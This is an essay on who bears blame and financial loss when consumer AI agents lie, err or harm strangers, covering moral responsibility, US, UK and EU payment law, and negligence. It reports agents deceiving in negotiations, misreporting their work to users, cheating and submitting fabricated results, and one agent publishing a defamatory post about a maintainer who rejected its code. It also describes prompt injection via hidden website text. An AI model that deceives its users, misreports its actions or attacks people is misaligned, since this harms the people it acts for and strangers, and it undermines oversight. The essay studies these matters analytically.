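*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes the same argument about crimes committed by AI agents. According to the paper, users can't predict what an agent will do even though they prompted it, because errors or a prompt injection may make it do something they didn't intend. But prompt injection is a poor example of a responsibility gap, because the attacker who planted the text is responsible.

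Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault, and that society shares their cost through taxes and insurance. He worries that such cases will become common as people rely more on learning machines.

### Could anyone have foreseen the lie?

The first premise is plausible if it concerns blame for lying, but too strong if it concerns every kind of responsibility. A driver who texts at the wheel cannot know which cyclist they will hit, but they are still responsible for the collision. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes two standards. The stricter one requires a free choice and actual knowledge of the facts. The other, based on negligence, requires only that a person caused the harm and should have avoided a reasonably foreseeable consequence.

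The second premise is true of only some users. A traveller using an agent for the first time has little reason to expect it to invent a death, since a friend sent to haggle would be unlikely to do so. A traveller whose agent did this last month has good reason to expect it again. Users' control also varies, because only some agents show them each outgoing message.

The third premise is the weakest. Providers can test thousands of negotiations before releasing an agent, and researchers already know what to look for. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, counts an agent as lying when it invents a person, an approval or a constraint and uses it as leverage. *DecepEval* (2026) gave nine models tasks with and without inducements to deceive. With inducements, the average deception rate was 37% in coding tasks, 51% in tool-use tasks and 87% in long interactions.

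Matthias anticipates an appeal to statistics and replies that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this doesn't rule out a particular error. That is true, but a provider doesn't need to predict a particular lie to be responsible for releasing an agent that lies. If an agent invents a fact in one of every 200 negotiations and conducts a million a year, the provider can expect about 5,000 such lies, and it decides whether to release the agent.

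Providers also seem to have some control over the rate. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) gave teams of agents an opportunity to cheat. When the other team member sent no message about cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash always did, and three other models did so about 80% of the time. Differences this large suggest that cheating depends on how a company builds its model, although the task was not a hotel negotiation. The model behind a consumer agent also usually stays the same between the provider's tests and the user's request, unlike Matthias's lift, which kept learning after its sale.

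On the fourth premise, Matthias counts people as responsible if they can explain their intentions, or if they are fitting targets of resentment, gratitude, blame or praise. An agent can explain itself and apologize, as the one that deleted Summer Yue's emails did, but it loses nothing by doing so. People blame software anyway, though that doesn't show it deserves blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 participants about a user who asked an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the user's at 45.

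*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood for some AI agents as a practical way to fill responsibility gaps. Its examples are an agent that keeps running after its owner dies and one whose owner hides behind shell companies. In the Lisbon case, both the user and the provider are easy to find, so there is little need to grant the software personhood.

### Carelessness, repair and shared responsibility

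One reply to Matthias is that a user can be at fault for delegating carelessly. Suppose the user had caught the agent exaggerating before, turned off its approval steps and written "get the price down, whatever it takes". This user could have foreseen a lie and prevented it, so the second premise is false for them. The reply fails for a user who asked politely and had no warning.

Even where it succeeds, the user is to blame for carelessness rather than for lying. Matthias similarly concedes that manufacturers might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point". It is separate from the question of who told the lie, but it matters a good deal to the hotel manager, who also wants to know who should have prevented the lie.

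One can also reject the first premise by arguing that a person can owe an explanation and repair without deserving blame. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and looking for patterns afterwards is too coarse to protect what she cares about. They argue that she should instead set rules beforehand, including when the agent must consult her, and revise them after inspecting its work. Because she had this chance to take precautions, they think she must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, which they call *strict moral answerability*.

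On this view, the Lisbon user should tell the manager that the story was false and offer to pay the $40. Similarly, a guest who trips and breaks a vase may have done nothing wrong but shouldn't just walk away.

This reply works for explanation and repair, but it leaves open whether anyone is to blame. It also makes users answerable for bad luck, an objection that Baum and colleagues address. Two users can set identical rules, yet only one may have to write to a hotel. That seems tolerable when the consequence is an awkward email and $40, but less so if the lie had led to someone losing their job. Users also differ in how much they can control, since a consumer may have only a few switches while the head of the research group can write detailed rules. The fewer precautions a provider offers, the less it can expect its users to answer for.

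Responsibility can also be shared. This reply mainly challenges the step from the premises to the conclusion, because a person who lacks full control may still have some. The user chose the goal, while the provider tested the agent and decided whether it could write to hotels without approval. Each can answer for their own part, and one's blame does not reduce the other's, so a reckless user is no less to blame if the provider's testing was also poor.

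Shared responsibility explains who is to blame when at least one party did something wrong, but if everyone took reasonable care, there is no blame to share. Sharing responsibility can also be hard in practice. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility in agent systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable" under current designs. The user could easily blame the provider while the provider blames the user.

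### The moral crumple zone

Insisting that a human be held responsible can put the blame on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people take the blame for automated systems they barely controlled. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

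One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly a plane that software normally flew, and amid confusing alarms one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The official French report described a combination of causes, including training and how the aircraft's systems gave feedback to the crew, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane.

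Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made a mistake, but she objects to accounts that leave out the people who designed the system around them. Consistent with this, participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments considered the user less of a cause of the harm when the story included the AI's developer.

The nearest human isn't always blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technician could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the accidents became public.

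Consumer agents resemble another of her examples. In 2015 Tesla proposed that its cars would change lanes automatically once the driver approved by clicking the turn signal. If the driver hasn't checked the road, the click adds little safety, but it makes the manoeuvre look like the driver's decision. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that keeping a "human in the loop" of AI systems similarly shifts liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim responsibility for the harms.

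A traveller's position differs somewhat from a pilot's. The traveller chose to delegate and received the $40, so it is fair to ask something of them. But they have no training in supervising software and can't inspect the agent's design.

### When an approval click makes the user responsible

Suppose the approval screen shows the whole message to the hotel, including the false claim about a funeral, and the user reads it and presses "send". The user is then responsible for the lie, much as if they had typed it. If the screen asks only "Request a discount?", a user who approves has agreed only to the request. A log that records only the click would look the same in both cases, so the second user could be blamed for something that is the fault of whoever designed the screen.

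It is harder to judge a user who could have opened the full message through a link but didn't. The message goes to a stranger in the user's name, so it deserves a quick look. But how careless it is to skip that look depends partly on whether other people skip it too. When most people fail a check, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the failure is strong evidence that the check is badly designed and only weak evidence that any one person was careless.

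Even attentive users can approve an action based on a false report. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) describes two agents bargaining over hats, books and a ball. One agent told its user that they would get the ball and both hats under a proposed deal, although the ball was going to the other side. The user approved. The agent identified the mistake in its recorded reasoning, but blamed the system in its next message to the user. The user made a sensible decision based on a report they had no apparent reason to doubt, so approving the deal doesn't make them responsible for the error.

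### Do people delegate their dishonesty?

In the cases so far, the user wanted an honest discount. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned 60. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

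| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll personally | About 95% |
| Rules | Specified what the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine: honest, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

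In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit feels less like lying than typing "six" after rolling a two. Some of the drop in honesty may come from the scoring, since only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, and a person who turned the dial at random would be scored as honest just 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported.

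In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a chatbot. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and there was no clear evidence that they did so more often with the chatbot. Some only hinted at it, and Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do the right thing but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

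The larger difference was in obedience. Asked to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. In a follow-up tax task, participants declared their earnings, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Models complied with about 60% of requests to cheat fully on this task. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests, even though refusing cost them money. A human assistant asked to invent a funeral may therefore refuse where these models would usually have complied.

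Warnings helped, but general ones had limited effect on the three newer models in the die-roll task. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting die rolls and came at the end of the user's instructions. But a provider can't realistically write a separate ban for every lie an agent might tell when dealing with a hotel.

The tax task is the same team's replication, and no independent team appears to have published one. The models are also old. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* didn't test obedience to a user's request, but its results ranged from 0% to 100%, which is a reason not to assume that current models would all comply. Asking an agent whether it would cheat may not reliably predict whether it will. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), models' stated willingness to take shortcuts was only weakly related to how often they cheated on impossible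 coding tasks, although the comparison covered just five models.

### Three users

Imagine three users whose agents all send the hotel the same message about a funeral.

The first user told the agent to say that their father had died, and is fully responsible for that lie. The agent was only the means of telling it. When the user in Carro and Lagnado's story ordered the AI to hack bank accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. The provider may also deserve some blame if its agent obeys such requests, but that doesn't excuse the user.

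The second user wrote, "Get the price down. I don't need to know how." They suspected that the agent might lie and preferred not to find out. Their ignorance is a poor excuse because they chose it. If they would have let the agent send the message even after reading it, they are nearly as much to blame as the first user, though perhaps only they know whether they would have. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, blame for the user fell to about 50 when the user had asked only for money, but nothing in that request suggested that the user wanted a crime committed.

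A vague instruction doesn't prove that someone preferred not to know. In the die-roll task, lying was the only way to raise the payment, so anyone who turned the dial to "maximize profit" could guess that it would lead to lying. But a hotel may lower its price for honest reasons, such as a quiet week, and most people who ask for a discount mean an honest one. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that make it easy for users to claim ignorance. A provider that offered a "maximum savings" setting without explaining what the agent might say would share the blame for the results.

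The third user asked for a discount, told the agent to say nothing untrue and required it to show them the message before sending it. The agent showed them an honest draft but sent a different one. This user took reasonable care and deserves no blame, but once they find out what the agent sent, they still owe the manager a correction and the $40.

Users may never find out that an agent guessed or cheated. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, and found that agents typically guessed results or made up files without reporting it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, models clearly explained the problem to the user in only 27% of the episodes in which they cheated.

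If the provider had also tested the agent properly and acted on what it found, Matthias is right that nobody is to blame for the lie. Whether the provider should still pay for the harm is a legal question, covered in a later section. The third user stops being innocent if they accept the condolences at the reception desk and keep the discount, because they are then deceiving the hotel themselves.

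## Who bears the loss when a purchase or payment goes wrong

Even if nobody is to blame for a bad booking, somebody still loses the $438. It could be the user, the hotel, the bank that issued the user's card or the agent's provider. Suppose the payment goes wrong in one of four ways:

- *Regret.* The agent follows the instruction and books a non-refundable room. The user then falls ill and can't travel.
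- *Misreading.* The user asks for three nights from "5/6", meaning 5 June. The agent books from 6 May.
- *Exceeded limit.* The user sets a maximum of $400, and the agent pays $438.
- *Fraud.* Hidden text on a travel website leads the agent to pay $438 to a hotel that doesn't exist.

Contract law determines whether the user owes the hotel the money. Payment law determines whether the user's bank has to refund it, and the card networks' dispute rules determine whether the bank can then recover it from the hotel. A user who is left with the loss can still try to claim it from the provider.

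### When a booking binds the user

Forty-nine of the 50 US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), according to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Because the act generally lets software form contracts for its users, a user whose AI agent books a hotel room can't get out of the booking just because no person saw the checkout page.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an exception in UETA lets individuals avoid a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, even one they made themselves. Companies can't remove this right in their terms, but they can provide that opportunity by asking the user to confirm the purchase. This gives providers a legal reason to keep approval steps.

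It is doubtful whether the exception covers an agent's misreading. Section 10 of the act concerns errors an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 30 nights instead of 3 on a hotel's automated website. In the Lisbon case, the user's own agent made the error, and the hotel's website probably displayed the May dates before taking payment. A court would have to decide whether the agent's error counts as the user's, and whether showing the dates only to the agent gave the user enough of a chance to correct it. The user must also report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the booking.

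UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national laws. It normally treats an automated system's action as the action of the person using the system. But the other party can't rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. This rule could help a user whose agent booked 30 rooms for one couple, because the hotel should have noticed. It probably wouldn't help with the May dates, which would look normal to any hotel. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

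### When a bank must refund a debit card payment

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rules, Regulation E, cover debit cards and other electronic transfers from US bank accounts. They limit a consumer's loss from an "unauthorized" transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it within two days of discovering it, and to $500 if within 60 days, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorized.

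The limits generally don't apply when a consumer gives someone else access to the account and that person does more than the consumer allowed. Suppose a woman lends her nephew her debit card and PIN so he can withdraw $40, and he withdraws $400. She bears the whole loss, as well as the loss from any later withdrawals he makes before she tells the bank he no longer has permission.

Lawyers disagree about how clearly this exception covers AI agents. The law firm Goodwin treats it as fairly settled, writing in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that a transfer an agent makes with the consumer's credentials is presumed authorized even if the agent acts outside what the consumer intended. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the exception's application to agents "unclear, at best", but warns that "consumers may be liable for mistakes their agents make". Its doubts deserve some weight because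 its members are banks, which would save money if the exception applied.

### What follows if the agent is not a person

Regulation E defines an unauthorized transfer as one initiated by a person other than the consumer, without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer. The exception for shared access also refers to a "person". The Ninth Circuit called Comet's agent a tool rather than a person, although it was interpreting computer-crime law. If courts took the same view of payments, a user might argue that the exception can't apply because they gave their card details to software, not a person.

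This argument would not help with the agent's own mistakes. If the agent is a tool, either the user or the provider initiated the payment, and the user bears the loss either way. If the user initiated it, the payment was not unauthorized, because it didn't come from someone else. If the provider did, the exception still applies, because the user gave the provider access to the card.

The argument is more promising for fraud, because a fraudster is a person the user never gave access to. The user can claim that the fraudster initiated the payment, using the agent as a tool. The bank can reply that the fraudster only deceived the agent, which is much like deceiving the user, and that Regulation E generally doesn't protect consumers who are tricked into sending money themselves. The regulation's wording doesn't settle who is right.

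### Credit cards and chargebacks

The Truth in Lending Act and its implementing rules, Regulation Z, limit a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50. But use counts as authorized if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Goodwin considers this standard broad enough to arguably cover an AI agent that exceeds its instructions.

Credit card users can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This gives them more room to back out of an agent's purchase, especially of something like a lamp, which they can refuse or send back. A non-refundable hotel booking is harder to dispute, because the hotel can answer that it held the room as ordered and that the user can't undo the booking by not showing up.

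A bank that refunds a card payment for a hotel booking doesn't necessarily bear the loss. It can recover the money from the hotel's bank through a procedure called a chargeback, and the hotel's bank then takes the money from the hotel. The hotel can contest the chargeback by showing that the cardholder properly authorized the payment, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains, but that is harder to prove when software made the booking.

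The card networks' rules protect cardholders more than the law does. Cardholders normally bear no loss on unauthorized payments, whether by debit or credit card, and they can dispute charges for undelivered services and cancelled transactions. If an agent misreads a date, the resulting dispute fits none of these categories well. The agent's provider also has no regular role in the dispute process. Six banks quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) say that disputes currently "do not involve all relevant parties". The hotel and the bank may therefore argue over a loss caused by software that neither of them chose.

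A user can also lose these protections if the agent pays another way. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may send payments through newer systems, such as those that use stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency), because they cost less. Those systems may offer no equivalent of a chargeback, so an agent that saves $5 in fees could leave its user unable to dispute a $438 payment. The six banks raise a similar concern in Reuters' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* (2026), although banks compete with these systems.

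### The four cases under US rules

The table assumes that the user gave the agent access to the card and did not approve the final booking.

| Case | Contract with the hotel | Debit card refund | Credit card refund | Who probably bears the $438 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Binds the user | No | No | The user, almost certainly |
| Misreading | Probably binds the user | Unlikely | Possible, but difficult | The user, probably |
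| Exceeded limit | Probably binds the user if the hotel couldn't see the limit | Unlikely, unless the bank had received the limit | Possible, especially if the bank had received the limit | The user at first, with a good claim against the provider |
| Fraud | No valid contract | Uncertain under Regulation E, likelier under network rules | Likely | The fraudster's bank or the user's bank, though less surely with a debit card |

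A user may regret a hotel booking even though the agent paid for it within its instructions and the hotel is offering exactly what it sold. US law gives consumers no general right to cancel an online purchase. UK and EU law usually allow 14 days to cancel one, but not for accommodation on specific dates. The user's best hope of recovering the money is travel insurance or a voluntary refund from the hotel.

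If an agent misreads a request for a hotel room in June and books a different month, the contract probably stands, because the hotel had no reason to suspect that the user meant June. The user could tell the credit card company that they never accepted the room, but the hotel would have a booking in the user's name for the dates it held the room.

A user's claim against the provider depends on what the user wrote and approved. "5/6" means 5 June in much of the world and 6 May in the United States, so the provider could argue that the user should have been clearer, and the user could reply that the agent should have asked. If the user had written "5 June", the provider could not blame the wording. A user who approved a screen that listed 6 to 9 May would have a much weaker claim, even if they had typed "5 June".

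When an agent books a room above the user's $400 limit, a hotel that never saw the limit can usually rely on apparent authority, and the shared-access exception makes a debit card refund unlikely. But if the limit is in writing, the user can easily prove the provider's failure. A user who decides to keep the room has lost at most the $38 above the limit.

Signed mandates could change this result. If the user's bank received a mandate with a $400 limit and paid $438 anyway, it would struggle to argue that the agent appeared free to spend more. The loss would then naturally fall on the bank, or on whichever payment company failed to check the mandate.

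The user owes nothing to a fraudster who planted the hidden text. Because the hotel doesn't exist, a user who paid by credit card can dispute the charge for non-delivery. The chargeback then goes to the bank that let the fraudster accept cards, and that bank may bear the loss if the fraudster has emptied the account.

The outcome is less predictable if the hotel is real and not involved in the fraud. Suppose the hidden text makes the agent book a room there for the fraudster, who stays for three nights. The hotel provided the room and received a working card, but the guest's name didn't match the cardholder's. The user's bank may refund the user and charge the payment back to the hotel. If the hotel can show that the user authenticated the payment, the loss may return to the bank or the user.

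### Payment rules in the UK and the EU

UK payment rules require "active consent" at the point of sale, which holds back agents that buy without asking, according to Downes in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, an article for the consumer group Which?. UK and EU rules on strong customer authentication normally require people paying online to confirm their identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. The approval applies only to a specific amount and payee.

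This check helps in some of the four cases more than in others. A user who sees "$438" may remember the $400 limit, and an unfamiliar company name may make a user suspect fraud. But the screen does not have to show the dates or the cancellation policy, so it does little to prevent a misreading. It also weakens the position of users who approve carelessly, because the bank can show that they confirmed the payment to that payee.

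A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer loses at most £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU, unless they committed fraud or were grossly negligent. A bank can't prove authorisation merely by showing that someone used the card details. These rules have no direct equivalent of the US exception for shared access, but a bank could argue that a customer who gave their security details to an agent was grossly negligent.

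UK credit card users have a further right under Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, which makes the card company liable along with the seller if the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents what it is selling. Section 75 covers items costing between £100 and £30,000. The Lisbon room is within this range, so the user would be covered if the hotel turned them away. They would not be covered if the agent had booked the wrong month, because the hotel would have kept its side of the contract.

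Downes notes that nobody yet knows whether Section 75 and chargeback would cover purchases made inside an AI platform. One reason for doubt is that Section 75 depends on a direct link between the card company, the customer and the seller. A provider that takes a user's money for a hotel booking and then pays the hotel could break that link.

### How companies assign the loss in their terms

Companies are setting their own rules before courts settle these questions. The US retailer Target added rules on AI agents to its *Terms & Conditions* (2026), last updated in March. The rules apply only to agents that both the shopper and Target have approved. An agent's actions "within the scope of your approved permissions" count as the shopper's own. The shopper must review what the agent does and promptly report anything outside those permissions. Target doesn't guarantee that an agent will "act exactly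 as you intend in all circumstances".

In *You Should Remember This Warning When Using An AI Shopping Agent* (Street, 2026), the news site SlashGear tells readers that an agent that goes rogue is "very much your problem". This warning is broader than Target's clause on permissions. Target promises to judge disputes by the permissions the shopper approved, the evidence of authorization and the law. If a shopper caps an agent's spending at $40 and it buys a $60 lamp, the purchase is outside those permissions.

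But the account rules in the same terms support the harsher reading. Under them, shoppers accept "responsibility for all activities that occur under your account or password", including when they use an agent. It's unclear from the terms how this fits with the narrower clause, so a shopper with the $60 lamp can't be sure which one Target would apply. Neither clause can cancel the duties federal law places on the shopper's bank.

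Shopify, which runs online stores for other businesses, holds its merchants responsible for sales made through AI agents. Under its *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service*, the merchant remains the "seller of record" and is "responsible for all aspects of the transactions" with its customers. This gives a shopper someone to pursue if an order never arrives, but it doesn't settle who pays when the merchant delivers what the agent ordered and the agent chose the wrong product.

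Providers also try to limit their responsibility, as Google does for Gemini's purchases. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on the user, under a doctrine that protects people from extremely one-sided contracts. But the Consumer Bankers Association reports that participants at its 2025 symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims against providers, because of the cost and because arbitration clauses often prevent them from suing as a group.

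American Express has gone furthest in the other direction. In April 2026 it announced that it would protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, and Payments Dive reports that it claimed to be the first card company to do so. The terms in its *The next generation of commerce* describe the protection as a future benefit for US credit cards. The agent must be registered with the company, and there must be a record of the purchase that the cardholder asked for and authenticated. A purchase counts as an error if it "deviates from" that record. The cardholder must first try to return the purchase if possible.

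Under these terms, the exceeded limit looks like an eligible error, since $438 is more than $400. A purchase the user merely regrets does not, because the agent did what the record required. Whether the misread date qualifies depends on when the agent made the mistake. If the agent turned "5/6" into "6 May" before the user authenticated the request, the purchase matches the record and the protection may not apply. If the record had the right date and the agent booked the wrong one, the user has a good claim.

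The protection may also exclude requests that are "subjective or non-verifiable", such as one for the "best" room. A card company can't easily check whether an agent has met such a request, and without this exclusion, users could claim a refund whenever they changed their minds. But people often word requests this way because they want the agent to use some judgement. The protection therefore works best for instructions that leave the agent little to decide.

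### Where the loss should fall

The loss should generally fall on whoever can most cheaply prevent the mistake, as long as they can afford the loss. Small losses spread over many transactions do less harm than a large loss that falls on one person.

Users can prevent some mistakes by writing clear instructions, setting limits and reading approval screens. This is a good reason for them to bear the loss when they regret a purchase. If they could always pass that loss on, they would have little reason to think before delegating, and hotels could not offer cheaper non-refundable rates. But users can't fix software that misreads dates, and $438 is a serious loss for many households.

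The provider can fix its agent. It can test how often the agent confuses dates, make it ask about ambiguous ones, and enforce spending limits in ordinary code. The provider can also spread the cost of errors across its customers. If one booking in 200 went wrong and cost $438, the average loss would be $2.19 per booking, which the provider could recover through its fees. A provider that bore these losses would save money by adding any check that cost less than the losses it prevented. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney argued at a November 2026 conference that providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

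Provider liability also has problems. Some users would falsely claim that the agent had misunderstood them, so the provider would need a reliable record of each request. A small provider might go bankrupt after a fault affected thousands of bookings. An open-source agent that a user sets up at home may have no provider to cover the loss.

*The merchant* has the least information about the user's wishes. A hotel can't tell that a guest whose agent books May wanted June, so making it pay would do little to stop agents from misreading requests. It could protect itself only by raising prices or turning agents away. InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) reports that merchants already worry about chargebacks for reasons outside their control. Merchants should still pay when they cause the problem, such as by hiding a fee or designing a page that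 misleads agents. A hotel could also let anyone cancel within an hour of booking, which would prevent many losses at little cost.

The bank can absorb the loss most easily and already has staff to handle disputes. Users are also likely to go to their bank first, since technology companies have historically offered little customer service, according to the Consumer Bankers Association. Banks are well placed to detect fraud because they see payments across many accounts. But a bank may know only what an agent spent, not what the user authorized. If it had to refund every purchase in which an agent misread a date, all its customers would pay for mistakes the bank could not prevent.

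According to InfoCom, the six banks propose that liability should reflect where a risk or error enters the transaction. The principle is voluntary, and it suits banks, which rarely introduce the error. It is still a sensible way to divide the loss between companies, but a poor guide for the user, who can't be expected to find out whether the provider, the hotel's website or a payment company made the mistake.

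A better arrangement would separate the refund from the final loss. After fraud or an exceeded limit, the bank would refund the user quickly and then recover the money from whichever company caused the error. If the agent misread the request, the provider would pay unless the user had approved a screen that clearly displayed the wrong dates. Users who regretted a purchase would bear the loss themselves. Providers would have to join the dispute process, from which they are now largely absent, and carry insurance or set money aside for claims.

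Companies could arrange much of this without new laws, since the card networks' more generous protections also began as private rules. Stern and Greenwood also suggest that a third company could become the user's legal agent for a fee, much as some payment companies already accept part of a seller's liability. Until something like this exists, a US user who lets an agent pay without asking is usually safer with a credit card than a debit card, and safer still if the card itself has a limit that the agent can't exceed.

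## What companies owe the public: liability and regulation

In the Lisbon case, the user, the hotel, the bank and the provider had all agreed to terms, and contracts and payment rules divide the $438 among them. An agent can also harm people outside these agreements, who may not know that it exists. They can't review its actions on an approval screen beforehand or dispute them through a card company afterward.

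### An agent attacks a stranger

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he turned down a code change that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. By Shambaugh's account, it had searched his past contributions for material to accuse him of hypocrisy, and it blamed the refusal on prejudice and insecurity. Someone claiming to be the agent's user later said anonymously that they had not told the agent to write the post and had not read it before it appeared.

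Shambaugh's most natural claim against that user would be for defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. US law protects opinions, so calling him insecure would probably not count, but a false statement about something he had done might. A private person usually also has to prove that the publisher was careless, while a public figure must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. A user who never read the post would probably not be liable under the public-figure standard. Shambaugh could argue under the private-person standard that it was careless to give software a public blog and leave it unsupervised.

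A claim against a provider would be harder. An agent that someone sets up at home may combine free open-source scaffolding, a company's language model and a blogging site. The model's developer can argue that it supplied a general tool and never saw the post. US law largely protects the blogging site from liability for what others publish there. For any of these claims, the injured person must also know whom to sue, and getting a court to unmask an anonymous account can easily cost more than suing over a blog post seems worth.

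Companies can't settle their liability to the public through their terms of service. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* describes new terms for Moltbook, a Meta-acquired social network for AI agents. The terms make human users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do. Such a clause may protect Meta against claims from its own users, but it can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to it.

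### What counts as careless

Many other harms fall under negligence. The person harmed has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Courts readily compensate injuries and property damage but are more reluctant when the victim has only lost money.

In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test for whether someone has taken enough care. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

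B < P × L

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose a provider's agents publish a million posts a year, and one in 100,000 falsely accuses someone, costing that person $20,000. That is ten false accusations and $200,000 of harm a year. An automatic check that costs 5 cents per post and catches half of them would cost $50,000 a year and prevent $100,000 of harm. A provider that knew these figures and left out the check would look careless.

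The numbers are invented, but the example shows why third parties need the law more than users do. The earlier rule for approval steps weighed the burden of asking against the user's own loss. A user loses nothing when their agent defames a stranger, and may find the approval step annoying. Neither the user nor the provider has much reason to want that step unless one of them has to pay the stranger.

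A user can be negligent too. Someone who turns off approval for public posts after the agent has insulted a person has ignored an obvious danger. But a user has a much better defence if they left the provider's default settings alone, especially if the provider never mentioned publishing in those settings.

Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the simplest legal version of the responsibility gap, in which everyone blames the machine. But the law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that the injured person was partly at fault.

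AB 316 bars the defence that an agent acted by itself, but not the similar-sounding defence that nobody could have expected the agent to act as it did. A provider using the second defence has to address what it knew, and the defence would probably fail if the provider's own tests had shown agents attacking people who turned them down. But the injured person would need to see those test results, which usually means suing before knowing whether they exist.

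Two earlier cases about software that businesses run for themselves support the same conclusion. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages.

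In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when employers used it. Workday argued that it only supplied the software. In 2024 a federal court in California let the claim go ahead on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which could make the company their legal agent. The court has not found that Workday discriminated, and its reasoning depends on the wording of employment statutes. Still, a company that provides AI agents to consumers could face a similar argument if it takes over a task and then says it only supplied a tool.

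### When software is a defective product

A negligence claim requires proof that somebody was careless, but a product liability claim usually doesn't. If a kettle's faulty wiring burns down a kitchen, the manufacturer has to pay even if it took reasonable care, because the kettle was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive extends this rule to software, including AI, according to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*. It covers only products that companies place on the market after the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law, which Amos-Stone's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime* gives as 9 December 2026. An agent launched in November 2026 would therefore fall under the old rules, at least until the provider changed it so much that it counted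 as a new product.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. As Weightmans explains, a court presumes that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose information relevant to the claim, as it must.
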